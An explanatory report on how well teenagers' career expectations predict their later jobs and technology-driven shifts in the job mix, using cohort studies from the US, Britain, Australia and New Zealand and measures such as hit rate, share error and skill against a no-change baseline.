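# How Well Adolescents' Career Expectations Predict Labor Shifts Driven by Technology

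## What it means to treat a teenager's career expectation as a forecast

A career expectation is the job a person says they think they will hold at a later age, often 30. Researchers have collected such answers from young people since at least the 1960s. The largest collection today comes from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs every few years. Students write in a job title, and OECD analysts sort the titles using a standard international classification. Some researchers run cohort studies, in which they question the same people again at later ages and can see what work each ended up doing.

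In PISA 2022, 58% of the students who named a job expected to work as professionals, a group that includes engineers, doctors, teachers and lawyers. In countries with a full record, that share rose from 48% in 2000 to 59% in 2022. Students in England expect professional work about three times as often as the country's labor market provides it, according to the OECD's *The State of Global Teenage Career Preparation*.

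Readers could take these numbers as a sign that professional work will grow or that many teenagers will be disappointed. Polls in which young people say that AI will cut jobs are similarly ambiguous. The answers may be evidence about the future, or they may only record what young people believed when asked. A good deal depends on how the question is worded.

### Expected jobs and wished-for jobs

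A career aspiration is the job a person says they would like to hold, whether or not they think they will. Researchers who want to distinguish it from an expectation ask about each separately. In *Adolescents' Occupational and Educational Goals*, Beal and Crockett (2013) asked high school students in a poor rural district of the eastern United States "What work would you like to do?" to measure aspirations and "What kind of work do you think you will probably do?" to measure expectations.

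Patton and Creed (2007), in *Occupational aspirations and expectations of Australian adolescents*, distinguished more sharply between the jobs students wanted and the jobs they expected. They asked 333 students at one Brisbane school what job they would most desire if "completely free to choose any job". Then they reminded the students that people cannot always do what they want, and asked, "What job do you really expect to have most of your life?" When the researchers sorted the jobs into six broad types, 30% of the students expected a different type from the one they wanted.

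Many surveys do not clearly separate the job young people want from the job they expect. In 1968 interviewers for an American study of young women said they wanted to talk about "your future plans" and then asked, "What would you like to be doing when you are 35 years old?" Shaw and Shapiro (1987) analyzed the answers as plans in *Women's work plans* but conceded that the women may have understood the question in more than one way. The U.S. Office of Education's *National Longitudinal Study of the High School Class of 1972* (1972) had seniors separately mark the education they "would like" and the education they "plan" to attain, but only the kind of work they would like. A Penn State questionnaire has students name the job they "want" at 30 and, two questions later, refers to the job they "expect" at 30.

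In PISA, the OECD (2003) asked students to name the job they "expect to have" at about age 30, but publications often describe the answers as something other than expectations. The OECD's *Dream Jobs* calls them "career dreams", and the headline of Teacher magazine's *Australian students' occupational aspirations* wrongly calls them aspirations.

The value of asking teenagers about expectations separately from aspirations varies with the group. In the Peruvian survey behind *Do high aspirations lead to better outcomes*, 96% of adolescents said they could reach the occupation they wanted, so a second question about expectations would probably have added little. Beal and Crockett scored each job by its public prestige and found that students with higher aspirations in one year raised their expectations over the next, but not the reverse. Even a carefully worded question about expectations will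 therefore partly measure aspirations.

### What the answer might predict

If the survey question is well worded, a teenager's answer could be a forecast of two different things. When a 15-year-old girl writes "nurse", her answer could be a forecast of her own job at 30, which a cohort study can check by finding her again. Combined with thousands of other answers, it could also be part of a forecast of the job mix, meaning the share of workers in each kind of work. A census can check that forecast without finding her again.

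The effect of a technology on the job mix is much harder to forecast, because it is the difference between the actual mix and the mix that would have come about without the technology, and nobody observes the second. Suppose clerks hold 15% of jobs today, teenagers' answers imply 10%, and the share fifteen years later is indeed 10%. The forecast of the mix was correct, but if firms cut clerks because they moved offices abroad, it didn't show the effect of computers, which the teenagers had no occasion to mention. Opinion polls about AI address the technology directly, but answers such as "AI will cut jobs" usually come without an occupation, an amount or a date, so there is little to check.

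### Hit rate and share error

The hit rate, H, is the share of people who later hold the job, or kind of job, they had expected. The share error, D, compares totals:

D = ½ Σ |expected share − actual share|

The sum runs over all job groups. D is 0 when the two mixes match exactly and 1 when they have no group in common. The factor of one half corrects for double counting, since each person missing from one group appears as a surplus in another.

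The two measures can disagree completely, because a survey can forecast the mix of jobs exactly and still be wrong about every individual. If 50 teenagers expect job A and 50 expect job B, and fifteen years later each group does the job the other expected, H is 0 because nobody got the expected job. D is also 0 because 50 people hold each job, as the answers implied.

If most people end up where they expected, the totals cannot be far off. When the same people answer at both ages and the groups stay the same, D can never exceed 1 − H, the share of people who missed. The gap between expected and actual numbers in any group is the difference between the number of people who left it and the number who joined it, so it is never more than leavers and joiners combined. Adding up leavers and joiners over all groups counts each person who missed twice, once in the group they left and once in the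 group they joined, so half that total, as a share of everyone, is 1 − H. In the swap of A and B, D is far below this limit because the misses cancel out. D reaches the limit when all the misses run one way. For example, if 60 of 100 teenagers expect professional work, 20 of those 60 end up elsewhere, and everyone else gets what they expected, H is 0.8 and D is 0.2.

Patton and Creed asked students which job they wished for and which they expected to have. We can treat the wish as the forecast and the expectation as the outcome. The two jobs were of different types for 30% of students, so D, which measures the difference between the two sets of shares, could have been as high as 0.30. It was about 0.1 over all six types because many of the changes canceled out. Investigative jobs, such as scientific work, fell from 29% of wishes to 25% of expectations, and artistic jobs fell from 21% to 16%,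 while realistic jobs, such as electrician or truck driver, rose from 21% to 23%.

So the total can be right even when the hit rate is low. A large D does mean that many individual forecasts were wrong, at least when the researchers measured the same people twice, which they often did not. The English comparison sets 15-year-olds against workers of every age, so the ceiling does not apply to it.

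Both measures also depend on how broadly researchers group occupations. Merging occupations into broader groups can never lower H or raise D. If A is nurse, B is teacher and the researcher records both as "professional", the 100 people who swapped jobs count as 100 hits. Broad groups can also hide new work. For example, the form that American high school seniors filled out in 1972 put computer programmers in the same category as draftsmen and dental technicians.

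Sikora points out in *Aimless or flexible* that researchers mostly either ignore students who name no job or fill in an answer for them. Muller, Duncombe and colleagues (2020) excluded the 13.2% of men who had given no expectation from their study of the 1980 American high school cohort, *Association of Job Expectations Among High School Students With Early Death*. If 100 students take part, 80 name a job and 40 of those get it, the hit rate is 50% if the other 20 are excluded and 40% if they are counted.

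### The forecast that nothing will change

Even a small share error may not be worth much. Job mixes usually shift slowly, and anyone can forecast that the future mix will equal today's. This is the persistence baseline, and a survey has to beat it to be useful. The comparison fits in one number:

skill = 1 − D(survey) / D(baseline)

A skill of 1 means a perfect survey, 0 means one no better than assuming no change, and a negative number means one that is worse. Say professionals hold 25% of jobs today and 30% fifteen years later, and that teenagers' answers had implied 40%. The baseline is off by 0.05 and the survey by 0.10, which gives a skill of −1. The teenagers were right that professional work would grow, and a forecaster would still have done better to ignore them. (If the mix does not change at all, the baseline's error is 0 and the ratio has no value.)

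Thirty-year-olds do different work from 60-year-olds, so the fair baseline for a cohort's jobs at 30 is the jobs 30-year-olds hold today.

Shaw and Shapiro followed white American women who were in their early twenties in 1968. Only 33% said they planned to be working at 35, but in 1980, when they were about that age, 64% were in the labor force. With two groups, working and not working, D is 0.31. The shift was already partly visible in 1968, when more than 33% of 35-year-old women were in the labor force, so the baseline forecast of no change would have come closer than the women's own plans.

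Still, the women's answers helped predict who would work. Of those who said in at least six of the first seven interviews that they planned to work, 82% were in the labor force in 1980, compared with 49% of those who said so once or never. A forecaster could have used the survey to rank the women by how likely they were to work, but would have badly misjudged how many would. Education explains some of the link between plans and work, since women with more schooling were more likely both to plan to work and to do so, but the link persisted when Shaw and Shapiro controlled for education, family income and children.

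### Automation risk scores and AI exposure

To study the effect of a technology, researchers often compare young people's career expectations with ratings of occupations. Two kinds of rating are common, and neither is a forecast of the mix of jobs.

An automation risk score is a forecast of how likely machines are to take over an occupation's work. *Primary and secondary school students’ career aspirations and job automation‑related risks* (Sowa, Smith and Manches, 2022) describes how Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford produced the best-known set. A workshop of technology experts rated 70 occupations, considering what engineers still found hard, such as creativity, social intelligence and handling objects in untidy places. An algorithm then learned to reproduce those ratings and scored another 632 occupations. The scores estimate technical feasibility. They don't account for whether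 firms will buy the machines, whether customers will accept them, or the fact that a machine may take over only some of a job's tasks.

AI exposure is how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. We cannot tell from exposure alone whether an occupation will lose jobs. If AI lets a translator finish a week's work in a day, employers may want fewer translators, or translation may become so cheap that they want more of it.

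No one can yet tell whether a teenager who expects to enter a high-risk or highly exposed occupation is mistaken. Predicting an occupation's future share of employment from its risk or exposure rating requires assumptions about prices, demand and how fast employers adopt the technology, and the error in those assumptions may be larger than the error in the teenagers' answers.

### How an answer could come to match the future

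When most people call a survey a forecast, they assume that the respondents know something about the future. Teenagers know things about themselves that statisticians don't, such as what they are good at and what they refuse to do. But it is doubtful that they know anything about the economy fifteen years from now, and the OECD warns that today's jobs will probably be different by then.

*The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) shows that yes-or-no answers leave a wide margin of error even when people judge their own chances correctly. If a survey asks teenagers whether they will work as professionals, someone with a 55% chance answers yes, and so does someone with a 95% chance. Researchers can infer only that the chance is at least 50% for each yes and at most 50% for each no. If 58% answer yes, the eventual share of professionals could be anywhere from 29% (half of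 the yeses) to 79% (all of the yeses and half of the noes). Some surveys ask for probabilities instead for this reason. A shock that affects everyone at once, as a new technology might, would widen the range further.

PISA asks students to name one job rather than answer yes or no, so the calculation applies only roughly. Still, students' expectations in England look too high. The share who expect professional jobs is three times the share of workers who hold them today, so even if only half of these students got such jobs, the professional share would have to grow by half for their generation.

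An expectation can also help bring about its own outcome through choice. A boy who expects to be an electrician looks for an apprenticeship and, a few years later, becomes an electrician. Patton and Creed cite earlier researchers who held that aspirations cause attainment rather than result from it. Beal and Crockett's data fit that view better for schooling than for jobs. Among students in their last year of high school, educational expectations had correlations of 0.45 to 0.67 with grades, time spent on academic work and the education they later completed. For the jobs they wanted or expected, the same correlations ran from 0.14 to 0.25. These correlations cannot separate the effect of choice from that of family background, which shapes both the plan and the result.

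Teenagers can also make their expectations come true by choosing a career and pursuing it, but this works better for individuals than for totals. One teenager's determination may win a place in medical school, but the number of places does not double by itself if twice as many are determined. Choosing a career also requires no insight into technology, so a teenager who expects to become an electrician can be right without ever having thought about automation.

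The remaining route is repetition. Children tend to name jobs they have seen adults do, and several studies reviewed by Sowa and colleagues link children's hopes to their parents' occupations. In 1972, the U.S. Office of Education had seniors mark their own preferred work, their father's work and their mother's work in three adjacent columns, which made the two generations easy to compare. A teenager who repeats a parent's job is in effect forecasting from the job mix of a generation ago, which resembles the persistence baseline with a delay.

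A poll is harder to read as a forecast when respondents are repeating the news. If 10,000 young people say that AI will cut jobs because they have all heard the same few predictions, the poll reflects those predictions rather than 10,000 independent judgments. It will be right if the experts who made the predictions were right. To show that the young people added information, a researcher would have to find that their answers were more accurate than expert forecasts made at the same time, or at least closer to the outcome where the two disagreed.

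## How often people end up in the job they expected

Most teenagers who name a future job end up doing something else. Researchers in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand followed up with teenagers they had surveyed, usually ten to twenty years later, and found that the share in the job they had expected ranged from under a fifth to about half. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the researchers counted matches.

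### The main cohorts

Rindfuss, Cooksey and Sutterlin (1999), in *Young Adult Occupational Achievement*, compared the occupations that members of the American high school class of 1972 expected to have with the jobs they held at 30. Participants reported their expectations several times in the seven years after high school, and their answers changed a great deal in their late teens and early twenties. Even at 25, fewer than half named the occupation they would have at 30.

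Among people who did not end up in the job they expected, men tended to move into higher occupations or become managers, while women tended to move down or leave the labor force. By contrast, many of the women in Shaw and Shapiro's study, who were about eight years older, had planned to stay at home but took jobs.

The lowest match rate comes from New Zealand. In *Teenage Vocational Behaviour*, Sligo (2014) used the Dunedin Study, which has followed one group of people since childhood, to compare the jobs that 858 of them had hoped for as teenagers in 1986/7 with their jobs at 32. Fewer than a fifth worked in the exact occupation they had named, although as teenagers they had felt confident of getting it. More became managers, tradespeople or unskilled workers than their answers had implied.

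Two British national cohort studies follow people born in one week of March 1958 and one week of April 1970. At 16, the 1958 cohort answered the question "what would you like to be your first full-time job?" and the 1970 cohort answered "is there an actual job you would like to do?" Both questions measure aspirations rather than expectations, and a first job may be very different from the job a person has at 33. Among 7,649 members of the 1958 cohort, aspirations at 16 still predicted occupations at 33, as did math scores, belief in one's own ability, certain personality traits, social background and sex.

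A smaller British study, Croll's *Occupational choice, socio-economic status and educational attainment* (2008), compared the jobs that individual teenagers wanted with the work they later did. It used a survey that interviews the same households every year. Between 1994 and 1999, 763 fifteen-year-olds answered the question "What job would you like to do when you leave school?", and 22% gave no classifiable answer. Interviewers reached 528 of the group again in 2004, when they were between 20 and 25. Croll estimated very roughly that half of the choices had led, or would lead, to the same broad type of work.

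*The factors affecting the educational and occupational aspirations of young Australians* (Gemici, Bednarz and colleagues, 2014) followed 2,170 people from the Longitudinal Surveys of Australian Youth. In 1999, at about 15, they said which job they planned to have after finishing their studies. The researchers compared that job with the one each person held at 25. They scored both from 0 to 100 for status, which combines the education a job requires and the income it brings, and divided the scale into four bands. Of those who had aimed for the top band, 39% of men and 52% of women had reached it at 25.

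Some people ended up in a lower band than they had expected, and others in a higher one. Among men who had planned on a job in the lowest band, 74% were one band higher ten years later and 20% were where they had expected to be. Among women who had aimed for the second-highest band, 34% had reached the highest.

The survey of the newest American cohort asked ninth graders in 2009 what job they expected to have at 30. Its last follow-up came about three years after high school, so researchers can check only college majors and early jobs. *What teens want to be* (Bledsoe, Smith and Scholl, 2025) compared the job students expected in ninth grade with their field of study about seven years later. Of those who had named a job and were in college, 42% of men and 44% of women were majoring in a related field.

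| Study | Asked | Checked | What counted as a match | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rindfuss and colleagues, US | up to age 25 | age 30 | the expected occupation | under 50% |
| Sligo, New Zealand | mid-teens | age 32 | the exact occupation | under 20% |
| Croll, Britain | age 15 | ages 20–25 | one of three broad groups | about 50% (rough estimate) |
| Gemici and colleagues, Australia | age 15 | age 25 | top status band, for those who aimed at it | 39% men, 52% women |
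| Bledsoe and colleagues, US | ninth grade | about 7 years later | a related college major | 42% men, 44% women |

### Exact titles and broad groups

The Dunedin rate is low partly because Sligo counted a match only when people ended up in the same occupation they had expected, so someone who expected to be a nurse and became a physiotherapist would not match. Croll required only the same broad occupational group.

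He had 2004 outcomes for 374 people who had named a job at 15. He assumed that those still in higher education were on their way to professional, managerial or technical work. The rows below give the kind of job people named, and the columns give where they were in 2004.

| Named at 15 | Professional, managerial, technical, or student | Skilled non-manual | Manual | Unemployed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
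| Professional, managerial, technical | 105 | 74 | 42 | 12 | 233 |
| Skilled non-manual | 9 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 37 |
| Manual | 25 | 22 | 50 | 7 | 104 |

Of the 374 people, 169 (105, 14 and 50 in the three groups) ended up in the group they had named. That is 45%, a little below Croll's figure of roughly half. Merging the first two groups into one "non-manual" group raises the total to 252, or 67%, because it also counts everyone who moved between those two groups, including the 74 who wanted a profession and were in clerical or similar jobs.

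Merging groups also makes chance matches more likely. Most of these teenagers named non-manual work and most young people were in it, so many answers would have matched even if answers and outcomes were unrelated. The share expected to match by chance is found by multiplying the share who named each group by the share who ended up there, then adding the results. It is 34% with three groups and 56% with two. The teenagers' answers beat chance by about 12 percentage points either way, so the rise from 45% to 67% gives a forecaster no extra information.

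The same young people also predicted the job mix badly. Of those who named a job, 62% chose professional, managerial or technical work. Of those working or studying in 2004, about 40% were in such work or headed for it. The share error over the three groups is 0.23. Assuming that the young people would split into the three groups as British adults did in the late 1990s gives an error of 0.13, so the survey's skill against this persistence baseline is about −0.8. The comparison should slightly favor the survey, because adults of all ages are a poor guide to people in their early twenties.

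Estimates of how many young people missed their teenage career goals differ widely, even within one Australian cohort first surveyed in 1998. *Adolescent occupational expectations*, by Sikora, reports that over a quarter had failed to achieve their goals by 25. Gemici and colleagues found that 61% of the men and 48% of the women who aimed for the top band of jobs fell short. Much of the gap seems to come from how the target was defined. Sikora and Saha (2011), who developed the measures of lost ambition that Sikora reviews in *Lost talent?*, treated any professional or managerial job as high status. Gemici and colleagues used a scale on which an accountant scores 81 and a sales manager 63, so a boy who planned to be an accountant and became a sales manager would count as a success for Sikora and Saha but a failure for Gemici and colleagues. Sikora's figure also seems to be a share of all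 participants, while the other figures cover only those who aimed high.

The loosest coding produces a hit rate near 100%. *Young Lives and Imagined Futures* (Schoon and Ashby, 2010) drew on long interviews with 19 members of the 1958 cohort at age 50 and found that nearly all had fulfilled or exceeded their teenage aspirations "in some way or another". Schoon and Ashby counted people who got the exact profession they had wanted, people whose job was at the same level, people whose job reflected a value they had held as teenagers, and people who had wanted to put family first and did so. Almost any outcome can pass, so this coding is nearly useless for testing a forecast, though it may be a sensible way to judge whether a life went as hoped.

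The choice of classification does not seem to affect measured career stability much. In *Eleven-year career stability and change as reflected in Project Talent data*, McLaughlin and Tiedeman (1974) sorted the same careers with three rival systems and found about the same stability in each.

### Age at the question and at the check

McLaughlin and Tiedeman used data from Project TALENT, a study that tested about 440,000 American high school students in 1960. They compared twelfth graders' career plans with the plans the same people reported one, five and eleven years later. Plans matched less well as the gap between surveys grew. They also became more stable with age, and were most stable between five and eleven years after high school. Overall, people moved away from intellectual careers and toward business and sales.

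Sikora's review gives a recent example of both effects among Australians who were 15 in 2006. Of the girls who expected a job in biology or health at 15, 37% still expected one at 22. Of the women who expected one at 22, 73% still did at 25. For men, the figures were 20% and 59%. The second period was shorter and began when people were older, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the higher percentages.

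These comparisons are between one expectation and another. Comparing an expectation with an actual job adds a further complication, because the check can come too early. Of those in Croll's sample who named a job at 15, 14% wanted to enter a profession such as law, medicine or architecture. In 2004, just over 1% of those in work were in one. Many were still studying or in junior jobs, and some of the 74 people in clerical and similar jobs will have gone on to management. Gemici and colleagues make the same point about Australians at 25, some of whom were probably working in shops to pay for their studies.

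Waiting longer solves that problem but gives people more time to change direction. It also brings in jobs that few teenagers name because people usually reach them by promotion. Only 3.5% of Croll's fifteen-year-olds wanted to be managers, but in their early twenties 7.4% of those in work already were. Rindfuss and colleagues saw the same movement into management among American men by age 30. Many people who missed their expected job therefore succeeded in a way they had not thought of as teenagers.

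Dropout can also bias the hit rate. In the Australian cohort, the response rate had fallen to 25% of the original sample by the time Gemici and colleagues made their comparison. They applied statistical weights to compensate but suspected that successful young people were less likely to drop out, which would make the hit rate too high. AIR, the American research organization behind Project TALENT, reports response rates for that study of 62% for twelfth graders after one year and 19% for ninth graders after eleven.

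Hit rates also depend on which students researchers count. In the cohort first surveyed in 2009, 28% of the boys who expected a job in science, technology, engineering or math were studying for a degree in those fields. That figure includes boys who never went to college, whereas the 42% for men in the table leaves them out. Bledsoe and colleagues also left out students who said "don't know", the most common answer among ninth-grade boys. All of these choices are defensible, but they make it unwise to conclude from two hit rates that one country's teenagers predict their futures better than another's.

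### What the answers predict after controls

Most teenagers do not end up in the job they expected, yet many of the researchers who report this also call expectations good predictors. They mean that a teenager who names a job is usually more likely to get it than a similar teenager who does not name it.

*Science related careers* (Schoon, Ross and Martin, 2007) examined who in the two British cohorts entered science, engineering, technology or the health professions. Among young people with similar family backgrounds, test scores, exam results, teachers' ratings and numbers of science subjects taken, those who had named such a job at 16 were more likely to work in one as adults. In the 1958 cohort, their odds of doing so at 33 were 2.7 times as high for men and 3.8 times as high for women. In the 1970 cohort, the odds at 30 were 4.3 times as high for men and 7.4 times as high for women.

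Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Take a man born in 1970 whose grades and background would otherwise give him a 10% chance of a scientific or technical career. His odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4.3 gives about 1 to 2, or a 32% chance. A woman who starts from 3% goes up to 19%. The answer at 16 more than triples the estimated chance in both cases, but because few people enter the field, both are still more likely to end up in another career.

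Expectations also predict the status of a person's job. Sikora and Saha found that young Australians with ambitious plans in high school went on to higher-status jobs, even after the researchers accounted for school achievement, family background, number of children and whether they had finished university. The effect was clearest for jobs the respondents saw as a possible career.

Croll's sample is small, but it can be used to compare young people who had similar exam results and different ambitions. He reports outcomes separately for children of professional, managerial and technical families and for children of manual workers; the figures here combine the two. Among young people with at least five good passes in the national exams at 16, 55% of those who had wanted professional, managerial or technical work were in it or still in higher education, compared with 40% of those who had not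 wanted it. Among those with weaker results, the figures were 33% and 20%. The gap was about 14 percentage points at both levels of exam results. The smallest of the four groups has only 35 people, so the numbers are rough.

Parents' occupation mattered most for children who had neither high ambitions nor good exam results. In this group, 38% of children from professional, managerial and technical families still ended up in such work or in higher education, compared with 7% of the children of manual workers. Ambitious children with good exam results did about equally well whether their parents had professional or manual jobs.

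Expectations also predict the field or kind of activity. Schultz (2020), in *Vocational expectations from adolescence to early adulthood*, followed 21,444 students from the 2009 American cohort through three surveys, the last of them three years after high school. She scored every expected job on six kinds of activity (realistic, investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional), so that an expectation close to the eventual job could count as nearly right. The scores were moderately stable from one survey to the next and moderately matched students' later majors and jobs. Gender and social background were the strongest predictors of how a student's expectations would change.

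Some of that stability has little to do with individual expectations. Bledsoe and colleagues found that girls in the cohort gravitated toward health, education and related majors whatever they had expected in ninth grade. A girl who says at 14 that she will be a nurse or a teacher therefore has a good chance of studying something close to it, but a girl who says she will be an engineer also has a good chance of ending up in one of those majors. Sligo found a similar pattern in Dunedin, where nearly all the boys aspired to male-dominated jobs and most later had one.

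These findings don't establish that naming a job causes anyone to get it. Test scores and parents' occupations don't capture other influences, such as stubbornness or help from a relative, that may produce both the ambition and the career. Schoon and colleagues also found that the link was weaker for men than for women and suggested that men can enter technical work without having planned to.

### Having no plan

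In most of these surveys, between a fifth and a third of teenagers give no usable answer, and researchers disagree about what happens to them. Some think a teenager with no plan is keeping options open, which might be sensible in an unpredictable labor market, while others think the teenager is drifting.

Staff, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty in early occupational aspirations*, tested the two views with a national sample of Americans. Those undecided at 16 earned significantly lower hourly wages at 26 than those with clearer ambitions, which supports the more pessimistic view.

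In Britain, teenagers who were undecided about their careers seem to have earned less as adults largely because they got fewer qualifications. Sabates, Gutman and Schoon (2017), in *Is there a wage penalty associated with a degree of indecision*, studied 5,318 members of the 1970 cohort and their wages at 34. Those who had answered "cannot decide" at 16 earned less, even after the researchers controlled for family background and school ability. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers also controlled for qualifications and part-time work at 34.

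Sabates and colleagues also compared precise answers with vague ones. A teenager who wrote "science teacher" earned no more at 34 than one who wrote only "teacher", and among those aiming for a profession, naming no job at all made no clear difference to earnings. Women who had aimed for low-skilled work without naming a job did earn less. Otherwise, people who had the right level of job in mind did not clearly earn less for being unsure of the title, which weakens the case for treating the exact hit rate, the strictest measure, as the one that matters.

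In the Australian cohort that Sikora followed from 2006 to 2016, having no career plan in the early twenties was a stronger predictor of poor outcomes than having none in the mid-teens. Young people without a plan in their early twenties were more likely to lack a degree, and their expected lifetime earnings were about 6% lower. Having no plan at 15 was only loosely linked to having none at 22. Among those with no plan at 15, 26% of women and 23% of men still had none at 22, compared with 19% of women and 16% of men among those who had a plan at 15.

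These findings can be reconciled if being undecided at 15 does most people no harm but hurts those who stay undecided or leave education early. The American cohort of 2009 fits this explanation so far. About half of the ninth graders who answered "don't know" (55% of the boys and 47% of the girls) did not go to college. Those who did go mostly entered fields typical for their sex, with a third of the men in science and technology and 38% of the women in health, education and related majors.

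### Why a hit rate does not test foresight about technology

Teenagers can end up in a different job from the one they expected for many reasons unrelated to technology. Sligo studied interviews with 91 young New Zealanders from a later generation, most of whom changed their plans within a few years. They described illness, family crises and failing to meet course entry requirements, and many lacked the money or connections to do what they had hoped. Rindfuss and colleagues found that family background, school achievement, marriage and children all affected whether Americans got the job they expected. The share of people who get the job they expected reflects all of these factors together. If 55% of a cohort end up in a different job, we cannot tell from that figure whether technology accounts for one percentage point or thirty. Correct expectations are no better as evidence, since a teenager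 can be right about a job without having thought about technology.

The hit rate can also hide how many teenagers failed to anticipate a growing occupation. Researchers calculate it from the jobs that teenagers name, but some of the people who enter a fast-growing occupation will have named a different one. Suppose 5 out of 100 teenagers expect to work in computing and 10 end up there, including all 5 who expected to. The hit rate for computing is 100%, even though half of the people who entered the field had expected another job. The statistics count those people only as misses for the jobs they named, such as teacher or mechanic.

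Something like this may have happened in Britain. About 14% of boys in both the 1958 and 1970 cohorts wanted a career in science, technology, engineering or the health professions. The share of men who had one in their early thirties rose from 9% in the first cohort to 12% in the second, mostly because more men were working in computing. Schoon and colleagues found that, among the boys' choices, interest in technology rose and interest in natural science fell. The boys born in 1970 may have sensed where the jobs would be, or they may just have seen more computers by 1986 than the earlier boys had by 1974. A hit rate is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

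Teenagers' general ambitions also rose as the labor market changed. *Career transitions in times of social change* (Schoon, Martin and Ross, 2007) describes how manufacturing jobs declined and service jobs grew while the younger cohort was finishing school. Members of that cohort were more likely than the older cohort to aim for professional work, and less likely to be in semi-skilled or unskilled jobs at 30 than the older cohort had been at 33. Their expectations matched the direction of the shift, but it was already under way when they answered, so it could have been forecast without asking them.

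Australian boys in 1999 had an unusually clear view of technology. Their most popular plan, named by 7.2%, was to become a computer support technician. Ten years later, 2.5% of the men were doing that kind of work, so more than six in ten of those who had planned on it must have ended up doing something else. It was still one of the three most common jobs among the men at 25, but too many boys had planned on it. Sales assistant, the most common job among these men, was not on the list of popular plans.

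To test foresight, a researcher would need to know which occupations a technology later shrank or expanded. The researcher could then check whether teenagers began to avoid the shrinking occupations earlier than the adults around them, or whether teenagers who expected to enter those occupations were less likely to end up in the job they expected than others with the same grades and background. Few cohorts are suitable, because the teenagers must have answered before the change and researchers must still be able to find them after it. Two suitable groups are the American high school students of 1980, whom Muller and colleagues traced into midlife, and Project TALENT's students, some of whom named jobs that computers could later do.

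## Expected and actual jobs in two generations that met large labor shifts

In 1980 the U.S. Department of Education surveyed sophomores and seniors at more than 1,000 American high schools for its High School and Beyond study. At the time, a man without a college degree could still expect to support a family by working in a factory or a trade. Over the next decade employers moved many manufacturing jobs abroad, computers became common at work, and blue-collar jobs became a smaller part of the economy. The boys in the study had named the jobs they expected before most of this happened, so the study offers an unusually direct test of whether teenagers foresaw a technological shift. Interviewers returned to the whole sample every two years until 1986, to the former sophomores again in 1992, and to both groups at about age 50.

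### Boys who left school just before blue-collar work shrank

The 1980 seniors answered a question about the kind of work they would be doing at 30. The sophomores answered two years later, as seniors, by writing down the job they "expect or plan to have" at that age and choosing the closest category from a list.

Muller and colleagues analyzed the answers of 11,680 of these boys, which fell into 15 occupational groups. To find out which groups later shrank, they compared the 1980 and 1990 censuses. Two researchers independently matched each census occupation to a survey group, and a third checked the matches. The team then calculated how much each group's share of all workers had changed relative to its 1980 share, so a group that fell from 10% of workers to 9% would count as declining by 10%. They left business owners out of this step because the census had no equivalent category.

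*Preparing for an Uncertain Economy* (Carroll, Duncombe and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, lists the changes for men and women together.

| Class | Group | Change in share of all workers, 1980–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining, mostly no degree | Machine operators and drivers | −17.2% |
| | Military | −15.4% |
| | Farmers and farm managers | −9.4% |
| | Laborers | −8.5% |
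| | Craftsmen | −7.9% |
| | Clerical workers | −5.5% |
| Growing or stable, mostly no degree | Service workers | +0.5% |
| | Sales workers | +3.3% |
| | Police and security | +11.6% |
| | Technicians | +16.3% |
| Professional | Managers | +2.3% |
| | School teachers | +5.3% |
| | Accountants, nurses and similar | +16.3% |
| | Lawyers, doctors and similar | +21.8% |

These changes have many causes. Carroll and colleagues point to computers and the movement of factories overseas, but the size of the armed forces depends on governments, and farming had been shrinking for generations. An occupation can also lose share while gaining workers. The researchers' 5% census samples contain about 4.9 million workers for 1980 and 5.8 million for 1990, so employment grew by about 18%. Craftsmen lost 7.9% of their share over the decade, but their number grew by about 9%. Only machine operators and drivers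 seem to have declined in number, by about 2%.

Muller and colleagues report the jobs that the men who survived to 2015, about 95% of the sample, expected in high school and held in early adulthood.

| Class of occupation | Expected at 30 | Held in 1986 or 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining, mostly no degree | 33% | 50% |
| Growing or stable, mostly no degree | 17% | 27% |
| Professional | 50% | 22% |

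The share error is half of 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.28, or about 0.28. The boys were right about the direction of change, since every professional group gained share during the 1980s and every blue-collar group in the list lost share. But more than twice as many boys expected professional work as were doing it when they were interviewed later.

Nearly all of the error comes from that one belief. Among the boys who expected non-professional work, 66% named an occupation that later declined, and 65% of the men doing non-professional work were in one of those occupations. The boys' answers predicted this split almost exactly, even though many of the men had hoped to be professionals. The match doesn't show that the boys foresaw which trades would shrink, because they could have arrived at the same split by looking at the jobs of the men around them.

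The men reported their jobs too early for an entirely fair comparison with their expectations. Former seniors, 40% of the surviving men, reported their jobs in 1986, at about 24, and former sophomores in 1992, at about 28. Some were still on their way to a profession or would later become managers. But only 22% of the surviving men had earned a bachelor's degree by the time the researchers collected college records, and most of the professional jobs in the list require one. In 1999, when the men were in their mid to late thirties, 28.6% of all employed American men held managerial or professional jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, race, and sex*. Men of that age may have done somewhat better than the average for all ages, but they are unlikely to have reached 50%.

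Muller and colleagues left out the 13% of boys who gave no expectation, which could also change the result. If all of them had expected non-professional work, the share expecting a profession would fall from 50% to about 43%, still nearly double the share who entered one.

Muller and colleagues don't report how many men entered the class of work they had expected, so the hit rate for this cohort is unknown. It can be at most 72%, because a share error of 0.28 means that at least 28% of the men entered a different class, even though there were only three broad classes.

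### The forecast of no change for the same boys

Neither version of the study gives the share of young men in each class of work in 1980, so we can only estimate the persistence baseline.

Each declining occupational group lost between 5.5% and 17.2% of its share. If these occupations shrank among young men at the national rate, the 50% who held such jobs in early adulthood correspond to between 53% and 60% of young men in 1980. A forecast of no change would then have had a share error of between 0.03 and 0.10, compared with 0.28 for the boys' answers. Even if the forecast's error was 0.10, the skill of the boys' answers is below −1.5, where 0 would mean they did no better than the forecast.

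The assumption about young men may be wrong. Firms that need fewer workers often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so young men may have lost these jobs faster than older men. But for a forecast of no change to have been as inaccurate as the boys' answers, nearly 78% of young men would have had to work in the declining occupations in 1980.

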